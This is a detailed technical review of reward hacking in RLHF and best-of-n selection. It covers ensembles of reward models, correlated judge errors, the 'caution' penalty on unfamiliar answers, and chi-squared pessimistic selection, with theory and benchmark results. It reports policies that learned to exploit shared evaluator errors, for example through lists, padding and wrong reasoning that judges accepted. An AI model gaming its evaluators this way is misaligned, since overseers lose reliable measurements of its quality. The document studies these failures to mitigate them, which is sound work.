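- **Assistant replies:** about 8% of the replies in the preference data were lists, among preferred and rejected replies alike. After RLHF against the ensemble, about 50% were.
- **Reddit summaries:** the summaries roughly doubled in length, and so did the longest stretch of text they shared with the post. Raters had shown only a slight preference for length and copying.
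- **News summaries:** training for factual accuracy made them shorter and removed many of the numbers. A summary that says less has fewer chances to be wrong.

Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that all members of the ensemble favoured these habits. The evidence is a little weaker for lists. When they trained a separate policy against each of the five members, three of the policies reached the point where about half of their responses were lists, so the other two members seem to have favoured lists less. The ensemble in this test used the mean of the members' scores, and using the minimum might have reduced the number of lists somewhat.

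They observed these hacks in policies trained with RLHF and did not report them for best-of-n, but best-of-n could also be vulnerable. If a base policy wrote lists 8% of the time, a set of 32 samples would include at least one list 93% of the time, and a reward model that overrates lists could pick it.

### Why disagreement can be low far from the training data

Members of an ensemble tend to disagree about close calls, where small differences in training can change the decision. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier findings that ensembles estimate uncertainty well in such cases but underestimate it for examples far from the training data. If raters slightly preferred longer summaries, all five reward models can learn that length is good. Given a summary twice as long as any they saw in training, all five may extend the trend, and changing the random seed does nothing to correct this. The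 researchers expect similar trouble with other uncertainty estimates that ignore distance from the training data, including dropout.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put the problem into a formula. Leaving aside the constant for each prompt, suppose that reward model j gives an answer the score

rⱼ = q + c + uⱼ,

where q is the true reward, c is an error that all k models share, and uⱼ is the model's own error. If these errors are independent of each other, then

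variance of the mean score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/k,

expected disagreement = ((k − 1)/k) × Var(u).

Averaging shrinks only the models' own errors, and disagreement measures only those errors. The shared error c appears in the first formula but not in the second, so it could be ten times larger without changing the disagreement. We also can't detect the shared error from the scores alone, because every model would give the same score to an answer of quality 4 with no shared error and an answer of quality 0 with a shared error of 4. Afrin and Shihab prove that telling these two cases apart requires either information from outside the ensemble or further assumptions about the errors.

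If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the mean score overrates the winner of n candidates by at most √(2v log n) on average, where v is the variance of the mean score's error. Suppose the shared error c and each model's own error u both have variance 1. At n = 64, the bound is 4.1 points for a single reward model and 3.2 for an ensemble of five. With infinitely many models, it would still be 2.9.

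*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) includes a more hopeful theorem on how fast an ensemble's average converges when its members are independent draws, for example from different training runs. But if those runs all use the same training procedure, the ensemble's average converges to that procedure's average result. If the procedure teaches every reward model to overrate lists, the average will overrate them too.

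### Models from different families

An obvious next step is to combine models from different developers. A common way to measure what this achieves is to convert k models into an equivalent number of independent ones,

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. However many models one adds, the result cannot exceed 1/ρ if the correlation stays the same.

Afrin and Shihab estimated that four reward models from three families (DeBERTa, Gemma and Mistral) were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. That figure may be too low because they measured errors against another learned reward model, and any mistake in this reference looks like an error shared by all four. They also tested five reward models on mathematics problems with known answers, using 32 candidates per problem. Taking the mean picked a correct answer on 12 of 120 problems, the minimum and the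 uncertainty penalty on 13 each, and the best single reward model on 9. The differences between the mean and the other rules are too small to draw conclusions from. The base policy was also so weak that for most problems none of the 32 candidates was correct.

Language models acting as judges show the same pattern on a larger scale. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

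Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that stronger judges can be less independent. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better answer in 91% to 93% of 400 pairs from RewardBench. But their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. The errors of frontier models from different companies were about as correlated as those of three Gemini models (0.42 against 0.40).

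The errors of frontier models and small open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small judges to six frontier ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8 and raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. But less accurate judges also add more errors, and the three judges from different companies still did better on their own, with 93.3%.

These studies measured judges on fixed sets of answers, but optimisation favours answers that exploit the errors judges share. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tested this by training a model on mathematics problems, with a reward based on how confidently four language models from different families judged its answers correct. Accuracy rose at first. With longer training it fell while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators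 accepted even when the solution was wrong. One of the four evaluators was the model in training, so the panel was not fully independent of it. In another run, where the model was the only evaluator, including the true answer in 1% of the evaluation prompts largely prevented the collapse in accuracy.

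## Penalising unfamiliar answers with a single reward model

Disagreement between reward models cannot reveal an error they all share. Another approach is to measure how unfamiliar an answer is and penalise it for that, whatever its score. Zhuohao Yu, Steven Wu and Adam Block do this with one reward model in *From Curiosity to Caution*. They call the method caution because it reverses a technique that rewards curiosity in reinforcement learning.

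### Random network distillation

A program that learns a game by trial and error may play for a long time before it scores. One remedy is to give it a bonus reward for reaching new situations. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) uses two neural networks to measure how new a situation is. The target network has random weights that never change, and the predictor network learns to reproduce the target's outputs in the situations the program has met so far. The predictor usually matches the target only on inputs like those it trained on, so a large prediction error suggests a new situation.

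The paper illustrates this with images of handwritten digits. Its predictors were trained on zeros mixed with one other class of digit, in varying proportions but with the total number of images fixed. The more examples of the second digit a predictor had trained on, the smaller its error on new images of that digit.

A sufficiently good predictor might copy the target even on new inputs, and then the error would not show which inputs are new. The paper raises this objection, and *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) describes a version of it as a serious drawback in practice, because the signal fades as the predictor learns to generalise. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) points out that the error is a distance without a natural unit, unlike a count of past visits, which matters when subtracting it from a reward.

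### From a bonus to a penalty

A reward model processes an answer in layers, and each layer turns it into a new list of numbers (features) before the last one produces the score. Caution uses the features from an early layer as the target, in place of a random network's outputs. Writing T(x, y) for these features and P(x, y) for the predictor's attempt to reproduce them, the penalised score is

r(x, y) − λ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖².

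The predictor is trained to minimise the same squared error over a set of ordinary answers. The base policy generates these answers from prompts, and nobody has to label them as right or wrong. Yu, Wu and Block used at most 5,000 examples. At selection time, the target's features come from the reward model, so the extra computation is about the same as scoring each answer once more, well below that of an ensemble of five models of the same size.

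The researchers rescaled both the rewards and the errors to have mean 0 and variance 1 on a separate set of answers. With a penalty weight of 1, one standard deviation of prediction error then cancels one standard deviation of reward.

"Familiar" here means typical of the base policy. The penalty should depend on how far an answer is from the reward model's training data, but the researchers use the base policy's answers as a convenient substitute. They say that reusing the reward model's training prompts would be the gold standard. If the base policy often writes something that the reward model's training data never contained, the predictor will learn it, and the penalty will be small even though the score is unreliable.

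### Results on three benchmarks

The base policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the reward model was OASST, from the OpenAssistant chat project. The researchers chose OASST because it did better on GSM8K than two newer reward models of similar size. They trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K's training questions, then tested it on other GSM8K questions, MATH-500 (harder mathematics problems) and BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning tasks, mostly outside mathematics). They drew up to 512 candidates per question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the best n and at n = 512.

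| | GSM8K, best n | GSM8K, n = 512 | MATH-500, best n | MATH-500, n = 512 | BigBench-Hard, best n | BigBench-Hard, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Reward model and penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K the penalty prevented most of the fall in accuracy, and at n = 512 it raised accuracy by 9.6 points. The gain is 3.3 points if each method is used at its best n, where the plain method reaches 79.3%. The paper's headline improvement of 15.5% is a relative gain that compares the penalised method's best result with the plain method's result at n = 512. The paper also says that the penalised method's accuracy kept rising with n, but its table shows a drop of 1.5 points from the peak.

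Using the penalty alone to choose the most familiar of 512 answers reached 80.3% on GSM8K, nearly as good as anything else the researchers tried there. So 8.8 of the 9.6 points came without the reward model's score.

They also compared the caution penalty with other sampling methods, including the chi-squared regularisation that *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* proposes. They found that combining these methods with the penalty was about as stable as using the penalty alone.

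### How they set λ

The researchers reran the GSM8K test with six values of λ. In this table, λ = 1 means that selection uses only the penalty, so λ must be a mixing weight here and not the multiplier in the formula above. The second column gives the equivalent multiplier, λ/(1 − λ), assuming the mix is (1 − λ) × reward − λ × error.

| λ | Equivalent multiplier | Accuracy at n = 512, reward model's features | Accuracy at n = 512, random features |
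|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 72.5% | 71.3% |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 76.0% | 72.1% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 80.2% | 73.1% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 81.0% | 74.9% |
| 1.0 | Penalty alone | 79.8% | 72.9% |

The best setting therefore weights unfamiliarity about four times as heavily as the reward. The appendix gives λ as 0.2 in one passage and 0.8 in a table of settings. Only 0.8 fits the main result, since 0.2 ended at 72.5%.

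Yu, Wu and Block don't describe using separate data to choose λ. They varied it on GSM8K, which also supplies the main result, so the 81.1% is probably slightly too high. The bias can't be large, because the results for λ from 0.6 to 1.0 differ by at most 1.2 points. They conclude that the method doesn't need careful tuning, which seems right for GSM8K.

On the other two benchmarks, however, the penalty alone did best, and on BigBench-Hard it was twice as accurate at n = 512 as the combination. A developer who tuned λ on GSM8K and then deployed the system on other questions would have given the reward model too much influence. The researchers acknowledge that λ should be larger when the reward model is less reliable, but measuring its reliability on a new kind of question requires labelled answers to such questions.

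### Why random features did worse

The last column of the table shows ordinary random network distillation, which uses a random network as the target. At its best setting, it recovered 3.7 points of the loss at n = 512, compared with 9.8 for the reward model's features. It also lowered peak accuracy at every setting; the peak was 78.9% without a penalty and 77.0% with the penalty alone. Yu, Wu and Block take this as evidence that the features must be somewhat relevant to the task. Two answers can differ in thousands of ways, and a random network isn't trained to give more weight to the differences that matter for quality.

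A more accurate predictor did not produce a better penalty. When the predictor had the same architecture as the target, its average error was 0.127, about half that of the simpler predictors, but accuracy at n = 512 was 78.4% to 80.2%, compared with 81.3% to 82.2% for the simpler ones. This fits the long-standing concern that predictors can generalise too well. The differences are small, though, and developers can't infer from a lower training loss that a penalty will be more useful.

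Deeper features helped in a small test with 100 problems and 100 candidate answers to each. Accuracy with all 100 candidates rose from 77% with two layers to 84% with ten. Each problem counts for one percentage point, so only the general direction means much.

### What it means that ignoring the reward model worked best

On BigBench-Hard, plain best-of-n fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%. *From Curiosity to Caution* argues that the reward model favoured superficial signs of quality on questions far from its training data, while the penalty favoured familiar patterns. That explanation may well be right, but it changes what the experiment tests. A penalty is supposed to correct a useful score where that score is doubtful. When the penalty does best alone, it is acting as the scorer, and the natural comparison is with other methods that need no reward model.

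The simplest alternative is to draw one answer and return it. The researchers show its accuracy only as a point on their graphs, but their tables give an upper limit. At n = 1 every rule returns the same answer, so apart from sampling noise, single-answer accuracy cannot exceed the lowest peak of any rule. That is about 77% on GSM8K, 11.5% on MATH-500 and 17.3% on BigBench-Hard. The penalty alone at n = 512 therefore beat a single answer by at least 3 points on GSM8K and nearly 5 on BigBench-Hard. On MATH-500 the minimum margin is 0.4 points, which is less than the measurement error. The combination's 11.0% on BigBench-Hard is far below its peak of 18.5%, so the penalty reduced reward hacking there but did not prevent it.

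The caution experiments do not include majority voting, which would be a tougher baseline. Majority voting draws n answers and returns the most frequent final result, so it also favours typical answers, but it needs neither a reward model nor a predictor. Hugging Face's *Scaling test-time compute with open models* (2024) found that it clearly improved the smaller Llama 3.2 1B on mathematics, with gains that levelled off after about 64 answers. Without a comparison to majority voting, we can't tell whether the predictor adds anything to counting answers, at least on questions that have a short final answer.

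### Answer format as a possible explanation

The prompt for GSM8K included an instruction to end with four hash signs and the final number. The published examples are three wrong answers that the reward model scored highly and three correct ones that the penalty favoured. Only the three correct answers include the hash signs.

One of the wrong answers was to a question about the difference between two people's laundry. The model worked in numbered steps but halved the wrong person's amount and got 50 pounds instead of 100. The reward model ranked this answer first of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. A short, correct answer to another question, about hamsters and guinea pigs, went from 976th to first. Yu, Wu and Block attribute the laundry answer's high prediction error to the missing format. They also write that most answers to easier problems contain the right result, and that the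 penalty filters out the ones that break the format.

The low scores on the other benchmarks support the same conclusion. Meta reports a score of 48.0% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH, a figure NVIDIA reproduces. On MATH-500, which is drawn from MATH, the best score for any rule in the caution experiments was 13.6%. Many BigBench-Hard questions are yes-or-no or multiple choice, so random guesses in the right form would score far above 1.7%.

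Hugging Face ran into a similar problem. With a simple prompt, Llama 3.2 1B scored far below the 30.6% that Meta reported for it on MATH, and switching to Meta's more detailed prompt fixed this. Hugging Face also avoided a sampling temperature of 1.0, which the caution experiments used, because the model would start producing Chinese characters mid-solution. It allowed 2,048 tokens per answer. The caution experiments allowed 1,024 on the harder benchmarks, so some of their long answers may have been cut off.

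The penalty may detect more than format, but a large part of its benefit could come from rejecting answers that are malformed, rambling or incomplete. A few lines of code can reject many of those without a predictor. To measure what the penalty adds, a test could discard malformed answers first and then compare best-of-n with and without it. For essays or advice, where no simple check exists, a detector of malformed answers would still be useful.

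### What the theorem assumes

Yu, Wu and Block also prove that the penalty helps in a simplified setting. They represent each answer to a fixed prompt as a vector y of d numbers and assume the following:

- The base policy's answers follow a normal distribution centred on zero, with covariance Σ.
- The true reward is linear, ⟨θ*, y⟩, and depends only on the part of y that lies in a small subspace V.
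- The reward model is also linear, ⟨θ̂, y⟩, and agrees with the true reward on V. All its errors come from the part of y at right angles to V.
- The predictor and the target are linear or simple one-hidden-layer networks with random starting weights, and the predictor trains only on vectors inside V.

Training on V leaves the predictor's weights for directions outside V at their random initial values. The predictor's error on a new answer y is therefore roughly proportional to the length of the part of y outside V, which is the part that causes the reward model's errors.

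Plain best-of-n obtains, on average, a fraction 1/√(1 + ρ²) of the best candidate's true reward, however large n is, where ρ² is the variance of the reward model's error divided by the variance of the true reward. With the right λ, the penalised rule falls short of the best candidate by at most a fixed amount. The best candidate's reward grows like √(2 log n), so the penalised rule's fraction approaches 1, and its lead over plain best-of-n grows in proportion to √(log n).

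Suppose V and the space outside it each have one dimension, with variance 1, so that an answer's score is u + v, where u is its true reward and v is the error. With a perfect detector and λ = 1, the penalised score is u + v − |v|. This equals u whenever v is positive, so overrated answers are scored at their true reward, while underrated ones are scored 2|v| below it. At n = 512, the best candidate has a true reward of about 3.04 on average. The answer selected by plain best-of-n averages 2.15, and the one selected by the penalised rule averages at least 2.8, because about half of the candidates have a positive v and are ranked by their true reward.

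The setting leaves out the problem the method is meant to solve, because plain best-of-n wastes part of its gain here but never gets worse as n grows. On GSM8K, it lost almost eight points. The theorem also uses a random target, the version that did poorly in the experiments. Its predictor trains only on V, while the predictor in the experiments trained on the base policy's own answers. In the linear version, answers drawn from the base policy would generally cover every direction in which answers vary, so the predictor would learn to match the target in all of them and the penalty would vanish.

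λ has to be about as large as the reward model's error per unit of unfamiliarity, which a developer doesn't know. The proof also treats the familiar and unfamiliar parts of an answer as independent, a condition on Σ that the theorem does not list. Yu, Wu and Block present the result as a proof of concept and call the assumptions strong.

### Unusual answers that are correct

The theorem assumes that what makes an answer unfamiliar does not affect its quality. In practice, an answer can be unfamiliar because it is better, for example when a hard problem has a common trap that only a few of the 512 candidates avoid. The predictor is trained on the base policy's mistakes as well as its correct answers, so a common mistake can look as familiar as a common correct solution.

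Here is an invented example with three candidates for such a problem. Rewards and errors are in standard deviations, and λ is the mixing weight from the GSM8K table.

| | Reward | Prediction error | λ = 0 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual method, falls into the trap | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Unusual method, correct | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Long and padded, wrong | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.00 | 0.00 | −2.00 |

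Without a penalty, the padded answer scores highest. With a moderate penalty, the correct answer scores highest, but at λ = 0.8, the best setting on GSM8K, the usual mistake does. The reward model ranked the correct answer above the usual mistake, but at this setting the penalty outweighs that difference.

How often this happens depends on how often the base policy's typical answer is right. On GSM8K it is right about three times in four, so preferring it is reasonable. *Majority of the Bests* offers some support for this preference more generally. Even with an imperfect reward model, the correct answer is often the one that best-of-n returns most frequently, though best-of-n rarely returns it with near certainty. But Hugging Face attributes the plateau in majority voting partly to tasks where the model repeatedly makes the same error, and a penalty on unfamiliar answers would presumably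 struggle with those tasks too.

*From Curiosity to Caution* does not report how many correct answers the penalty rejected, or how well it worked on problems where correct answers were rare. Research on reinforcement learning has not settled whether prediction errors make a good penalty. The paper cites one negative result and two positive ones, all from outside language models. A developer with some labelled questions could test the penalty by comparing the prediction errors of correct and incorrect answers to the same question. If correct answers are often among the less familiar ones, a λ of 0.8 will discard them.

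## Limiting how far selection departs from the base policy

A selection rule can also be cautious by limiting how much more often it returns any given answer than the base policy would. Unlike the caution penalty, this approach doesn't judge each answer by how familiar it looks. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang et al., ICML 2025) develops a theory of it. The paper proves how well any selection rule can do with an imperfect reward model, shows that best-of-n can fall short of that limit, and proposes a rule called InferenceTimePessimism that reaches it up to a constant factor.

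### Regret, reward error and policy coverage

The analysis takes one prompt at a time. True rewards and scores both lie between 0 and a maximum, which is 1 in the examples below. Three quantities matter:

- **Regret** is the average true reward of a comparator minus that of the selection rule. The comparator is whatever standard one hopes to match, such as a policy that always answers correctly.
- **Reward error, ε²,** is the average squared difference between the reward model's score and the true reward, over answers that the base policy writes.
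- **Policy coverage, C,** compares the comparator with the base policy. For each answer, divide the comparator's probability by the base policy's, then average this ratio over the comparator's answers.

C is the average of π*(y)/π(y) over answers y drawn from the comparator π*, where π is the base policy. C equals 1 when the two are identical, and a high C means poor coverage. Suppose the base policy is right one time in ten, and the comparator keeps drawing from it until it gets a correct answer. Each correct answer is then ten times as likely under the comparator, so C = 10.

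Because ε² is an average over the base policy's answers, a developer can reduce it by training the reward model on such answers. But ε² can be small even if the reward model makes large errors on rare answers. Suppose the base policy writes a certain kind of worthless answer once in 10,000 answers, the reward model gives it the top score of 1, and all other scores are exact. Then ε² is 0.0001 and ε is 0.01, but a sample of 10,000 candidates has a 63% chance of including at least one of these worthless answers.

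### A limit that no method can beat

Huang, Block and their colleagues prove that for any selection method, and any C of at least 16 that the base policy allows, there is a problem on which the regret is at least

¼·√(C·ε²).

A simple case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose the reward model gives every answer the same score, but a tenth of the answers are better than the rest by an amount δ. If the scores are exact for the other nine tenths, ε² = δ²/10, so δ = √(10·ε²). A comparator that always picks from the better tenth has C = 10 and beats the base policy by nearly δ. Drawing more candidates doesn't help, because the better answers have the same score as the rest.

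With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, √(C·ε²) is about 0.03, though this figure is only illustrative because C = 10 is below the range that the formal result covers. An ε of 0.01 is also very optimistic. If one answer in ten is correct, a useless reward model that scores every answer 0.1 has ε² = 0.09, which makes √(C·ε²) about 0.95, nearly the whole range of rewards. Reducing √(C·ε²) to 0.1 would require an ε² of 0.001, which is 90 times smaller. For many real reward models, the bounds will therefore guarantee little in absolute terms, and they are more useful for comparing selection rules. The researchers also acknowledge that mean squared error may not be the tightest measure of a reward model's quality, which would make the bounds too pessimistic.

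### What happens to best-of-n as n grows

Ignoring constant factors, and once n is large enough, the regret of best-of-n is at most

C·log(1/ε)/n + √(n·ε²).

The table evaluates the bound for C = 10 and ε = 0.01.

| n | Good answers missed, C·log(1/ε)/n | Errors exploited, √(n·ε²) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 440 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| 2,000 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
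| 10,000 | Under 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The best n is about 440, where the bound is 0.31, roughly ten times the 0.03 from the lower limit. By n = 10,000, the bound has reached the maximum reward, so it guarantees nothing.

The term C·log(1/ε)/n accounts for good answers that the sample misses. The ratio of the comparator's probability to the base policy's averages C over the comparator's answers, so at most a fraction C/M of those answers can have a ratio above M. The rest are common enough under the base policy that about M·log(1/ε) draws can match the comparator on them, at least by the reward model's scores. Setting n = M·log(1/ε) turns C/M into C·log(1/ε)/n.

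The term √(n·ε²) accounts for answers that the reward model overrates. Best-of-n can return an answer only if it appears among the n draws, so no answer becomes more than n times as likely as under the base policy. For a given ε², errors therefore do the most damage when they are concentrated on about one answer in n. At n = 440, for example, a reward model could overrate one answer in 440 by 0.21 and still have ε = 0.01.

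Raising n finds better answers but also exposes the system to larger errors, and best-of-n has no other setting to separate the two effects. At the best n, its regret bound shrinks in proportion to ε^(2/3), apart from a logarithmic factor, while the lower limit shrinks in proportion to ε. Reducing the best-of-n bound tenfold therefore requires an ε about 32 times smaller. Huang, Block and their colleagues also construct problems on which best-of-n has regret of this order for every n, so a better proof could not close the gap.

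Best-of-n does much better when none of the ratios is large. If the largest ratio is C∞, the bound becomes exp(−n/C∞) + √(n·ε²). In the example where one answer in ten is correct, every ratio is 10, so the best n is about 50 and the bound is about 0.08, which is much closer to 0.03. But the largest ratio can be far above the average. If a comparator gives 1% of its probability to an answer that the base policy writes once in 100,000 times, and otherwise follows the base policy, C is about 11 but C∞ is 1,000. Sriraman and Block later reached a more favourable conclusion about best-of-n when success is measured by win rate.

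### How InferenceTimePessimism chooses an answer

InferenceTimePessimism has a second setting, β, which controls caution separately from n. The rule works as follows:

1. Draw n answers from the base policy and score them.
2. Find the constant t for which the average of max(0, (score − t)/β) over the n answers is exactly 1.
3. Give each answer the weight max(0, (score − t)/β). The weight is the number of times likelier the answer should be than under the base policy, and anything scoring below t gets 0.
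4. Draw another n answers and go through them in order. Accept each with a probability equal to its weight divided by (1 − t)/β, the weight of an answer with the maximum score. Return the first accepted answer, or one more draw from the base policy if all n fail.

If four made-up scores are 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, and β = 0.1, the amounts by which the scores exceed t must add up to 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 for the average weight to be 1.

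The four scores sum to 2.2. If all four exceed t, then 2.2 − 4t = 0.4, so t = 0.45. But 0.2 is below 0.45, so it has to be dropped. That leaves 2.0 − 3t = 0.4, so t is about 0.53, and the score of 0.4 is now too low. Dropping it as well leaves 1.6 − 2t = 0.4, so t = 0.6. Both remaining scores are above 0.6, so t = 0.6 is the solution. The weights are 0, 0, 1 and 3, which average 1 as required.

If these four answers were all that the base policy ever wrote, each equally often, the rule would return them with the following probabilities:

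| β | t | Score 0.2 | Score 0.4 | Score 0.7 | Score 0.9 | Average draws until one is accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.70 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 6.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0% | 0% | 25% | 75% | 4.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.15 | 3% | 16% | 34% | 47% | 2.1 |

A small β makes the rule behave like best-of-n, and a very large one makes it behave like the base policy. Adding a constant to every score and to the maximum raises t by the same amount and changes nothing else, so the reward model's arbitrary zero point doesn't affect selection. The scale does matter, because if all the scores double, β must also double to keep the same behavior.

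Whatever the value of β, InferenceTimePessimism never gives a higher-scoring answer a lower chance of acceptance than a lower-scoring one. The penalties for disagreement and unfamiliarity, by contrast, can move a doubtful answer below a safer one that the reward model scored lower. InferenceTimePessimism protects against overrated answers only by choosing the top-scoring candidates less consistently.

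### Why the chi-squared penalty is a form of pessimism

The weights are the solution to an optimisation problem. Let p be any way of choosing answers to the prompt. The rule looks for the p that maximises

average score under p − β × D(p),

where D(p) is the chi-squared divergence from the base policy, defined here as half the average of (p(y)/π(y) − 1)² over the base policy's answers. In the example with β = 0.1, returning the top two answers 75% and 25% of the time gives an average score of 0.85 and a divergence of 0.75, for a total of 0.775. Always returning the top answer gives 0.9 − 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.75, which is slightly worse.

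This penalty has a direct connection to the reward model's errors. Write C(p) for the policy coverage calculated with p as the comparator, which equals 1 + 2D(p). By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the scores of answers chosen by p are wrong by at most √(C(p)·ε²) on average. This square root is never larger than (β/2)·C(p) + ε²/(2β), because a geometric mean cannot exceed an arithmetic mean. It follows that

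true reward under p ≥ average score under p − (β/2)·C(p) − ε²/(2β).

The last term is the same for every p, and (β/2)·C(p) differs from β·D(p) only by a constant. The rule therefore chooses the p with the highest guaranteed true reward under this error bound. This is the same pessimism as before, applied to the whole distribution of selected answers.

The calculation assumes that errors in the scores are wherever they would do the most harm, which is on the answers that selection makes much more likely, so nobody has to estimate which scores are unreliable. Two answers with the same score get the same weight, even if one is ordinary and the other is bizarre. A general-audience summary of *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* describes the method as penalising highly scored answers with high uncertainty, which is true only in the indirect sense that the method assumes the errors are on the answers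 selection favours.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, had already used the chi-squared penalty to train language models on preference data. They argue that chi-squared divergence, unlike KL divergence, indicates how far a reward model's accuracy on the base policy's answers carries over to a different policy.

### Why a KL penalty is too weak

Replacing the chi-squared divergence with KL divergence gives each answer a weight proportional to exp(score/β). With β = 0.1, the weights of two answers can differ by a factor of up to e¹⁰, about 22,000. With the same β, the chi-squared penalty makes an answer at most 11 times as likely as it is under the base policy.

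Comparing the two penalties at the same β is not entirely fair, since a developer could use a larger β with KL. But they also rise at very different rates. The table compares restricting selection to a tenth of the base policy's answers with restricting it to one in 10,000. The last column gives the largest average error the selected answers could have with ε = 0.01.

| Selection restricted to | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence | Largest average error |
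|---|---|---|---|
| 1 answer in 10 | 2.3 | 4.5 | 0.03 |
| 1 answer in 10,000 | 9.2 | 5,000 | 1.00 |

From the safe move to the risky one, the possible error grows about 32-fold, but the KL cost only quadruples. A KL penalty strong enough to prevent the risky move would therefore also discourage much of the safe one. Huang and colleagues give an example from training in which every strength of KL penalty either allows over-optimisation or is far too conservative. The chi-squared cost grows faster than the possible error, so a moderate β can allow the safe move and still rule out the risky one.

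The same difference appears in best-of-n. If no candidates tie, C for the selected answers is n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2. Going from 64 to 12,500 candidates adds only a few nats of KL divergence, but it multiplies C by nearly 200 and the largest error that selection could be exploiting, √(C·ε²), by about 14.

When a KL penalty is applied by accepting and rejecting answers, the number of draws can also grow like exp(1/β), compared with roughly 1/β for a chi-squared penalty. Some randomness in selection can still help without a chi-squared penalty. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) analyses soft best-of-n, which picks one of the n candidates at random, with higher probability for higher scores. In its experiments with a weak reward model, performance fell at large n, and its theory implies that some degree of softening does better than plain best-of-n in that case.

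### Why more draws do not make it worse

Best-of-n compares each new candidate with all the earlier ones, so an answer with an undeservedly high score displaces the others as soon as it appears. InferenceTimePessimism stops at the first accepted answer, so later draws cannot replace it. Increasing n only makes the estimate of t more accurate and reduces the chance that no answer is accepted.

If the worthless answer that the base policy writes once in 10,000 times outscores everything else, best-of-n returns it 63% of the time at n = 10,000 and almost always at n = 100,000. With β = 0.1 and enough draws for t to settle, InferenceTimePessimism returns it at most about 0.11% of the time, however large n is.

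The formal guarantee, again ignoring constants, is that regret is at most

√(C·ε²) + β·C + ε²/β

once n is at least about (1/β)·log(1/(β·ε)). Too large a β holds selection too close to the base policy, which increases β·C. Too small a β lets selection exploit errors, which increases ε²/β. The best value is ε/√C, and it makes all three terms equal. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, that is a β of about 0.003 and a total of about 0.09, compared with 0.31 for best-of-n at its best n.

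The guarantee takes more computation. In this example the rule needs about 3,300 draws, while best-of-n needs 440 to perform at its best. Any method that reaches the lower limit provably needs a number of draws at least proportional to 1/ε, so some of the extra computation is unavoidable.

The bound does not depend on n, so performance cannot fall below the guaranteed level as n grows. Although the rule is called "scaling-monotonic", the proof establishes only this lower bound, and performance can still decline. If the rule does better than its guarantee at a small n, more draws may bring performance back down towards the guaranteed level.

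### How it did on mathematics and chemistry questions

Huang, Block and their colleagues tested the rule on the roughly 1,000 test questions of GSM8K, 512 questions from MATH, and about 200 college mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. The base policies had 2 to 7 billion parameters. The four reward models ranged from OASST, with 1.4 billion parameters, to ArmoRM, built on an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The researchers generated about 20,000 answers to each question and drew 50 random subsets of these answers for each test.

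The next table compares best-of-n at n = 8,192 with InferenceTimePessimism at the same budget and the best β the researchers tried. The figures are percentage changes in GSM8K accuracy relative to the base policy, with standard errors between 0.8 and 2.0.

| Base policy | OASST, best-of-n | OASST, pessimism | ArmoRM, best-of-n | ArmoRM, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6 | 0.9 | 13.1 | 12.4 |
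| Phi-3-Small | −3.1 | 0.3 | 5.9 | 4.8 |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1 | 4.2 | 63.7 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4 | 5.2 | 30.5 | 29.7 |

With OASST, best-of-n made every base policy less accurate, while pessimism made each slightly more accurate. With ArmoRM, best-of-n beat pessimism for every base policy, by more than 10 points for Mistral-7B. The choice of reward model mattered far more than the selection rule. Mistral-7B gained 4.2% from pessimism with OASST, but 63.7% from plain best-of-n with ArmoRM.

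The other tasks and reward models followed a similar pattern. The published tables contain 44 combinations of task, base policy and reward model. Pessimism was more accurate in 20 of the 22 with the two smaller reward models, but in only 8 of the 22 with the two larger ones. Many of these differences are smaller than their margins of error, especially on MMLU.

The researchers plotted ArmoRM's scores for one GSM8K question to see why it resisted over-optimisation. The highest-scoring wrong answer ranked below the highest-scoring correct ones, so best-of-n would always select a correct answer from a large enough sample. In such a case, being cautious only makes the system return lower-ranked answers more often. A β close to zero would make the rule almost identical to best-of-n, so a wider search over β might have removed most of the gap for Mistral-7B.

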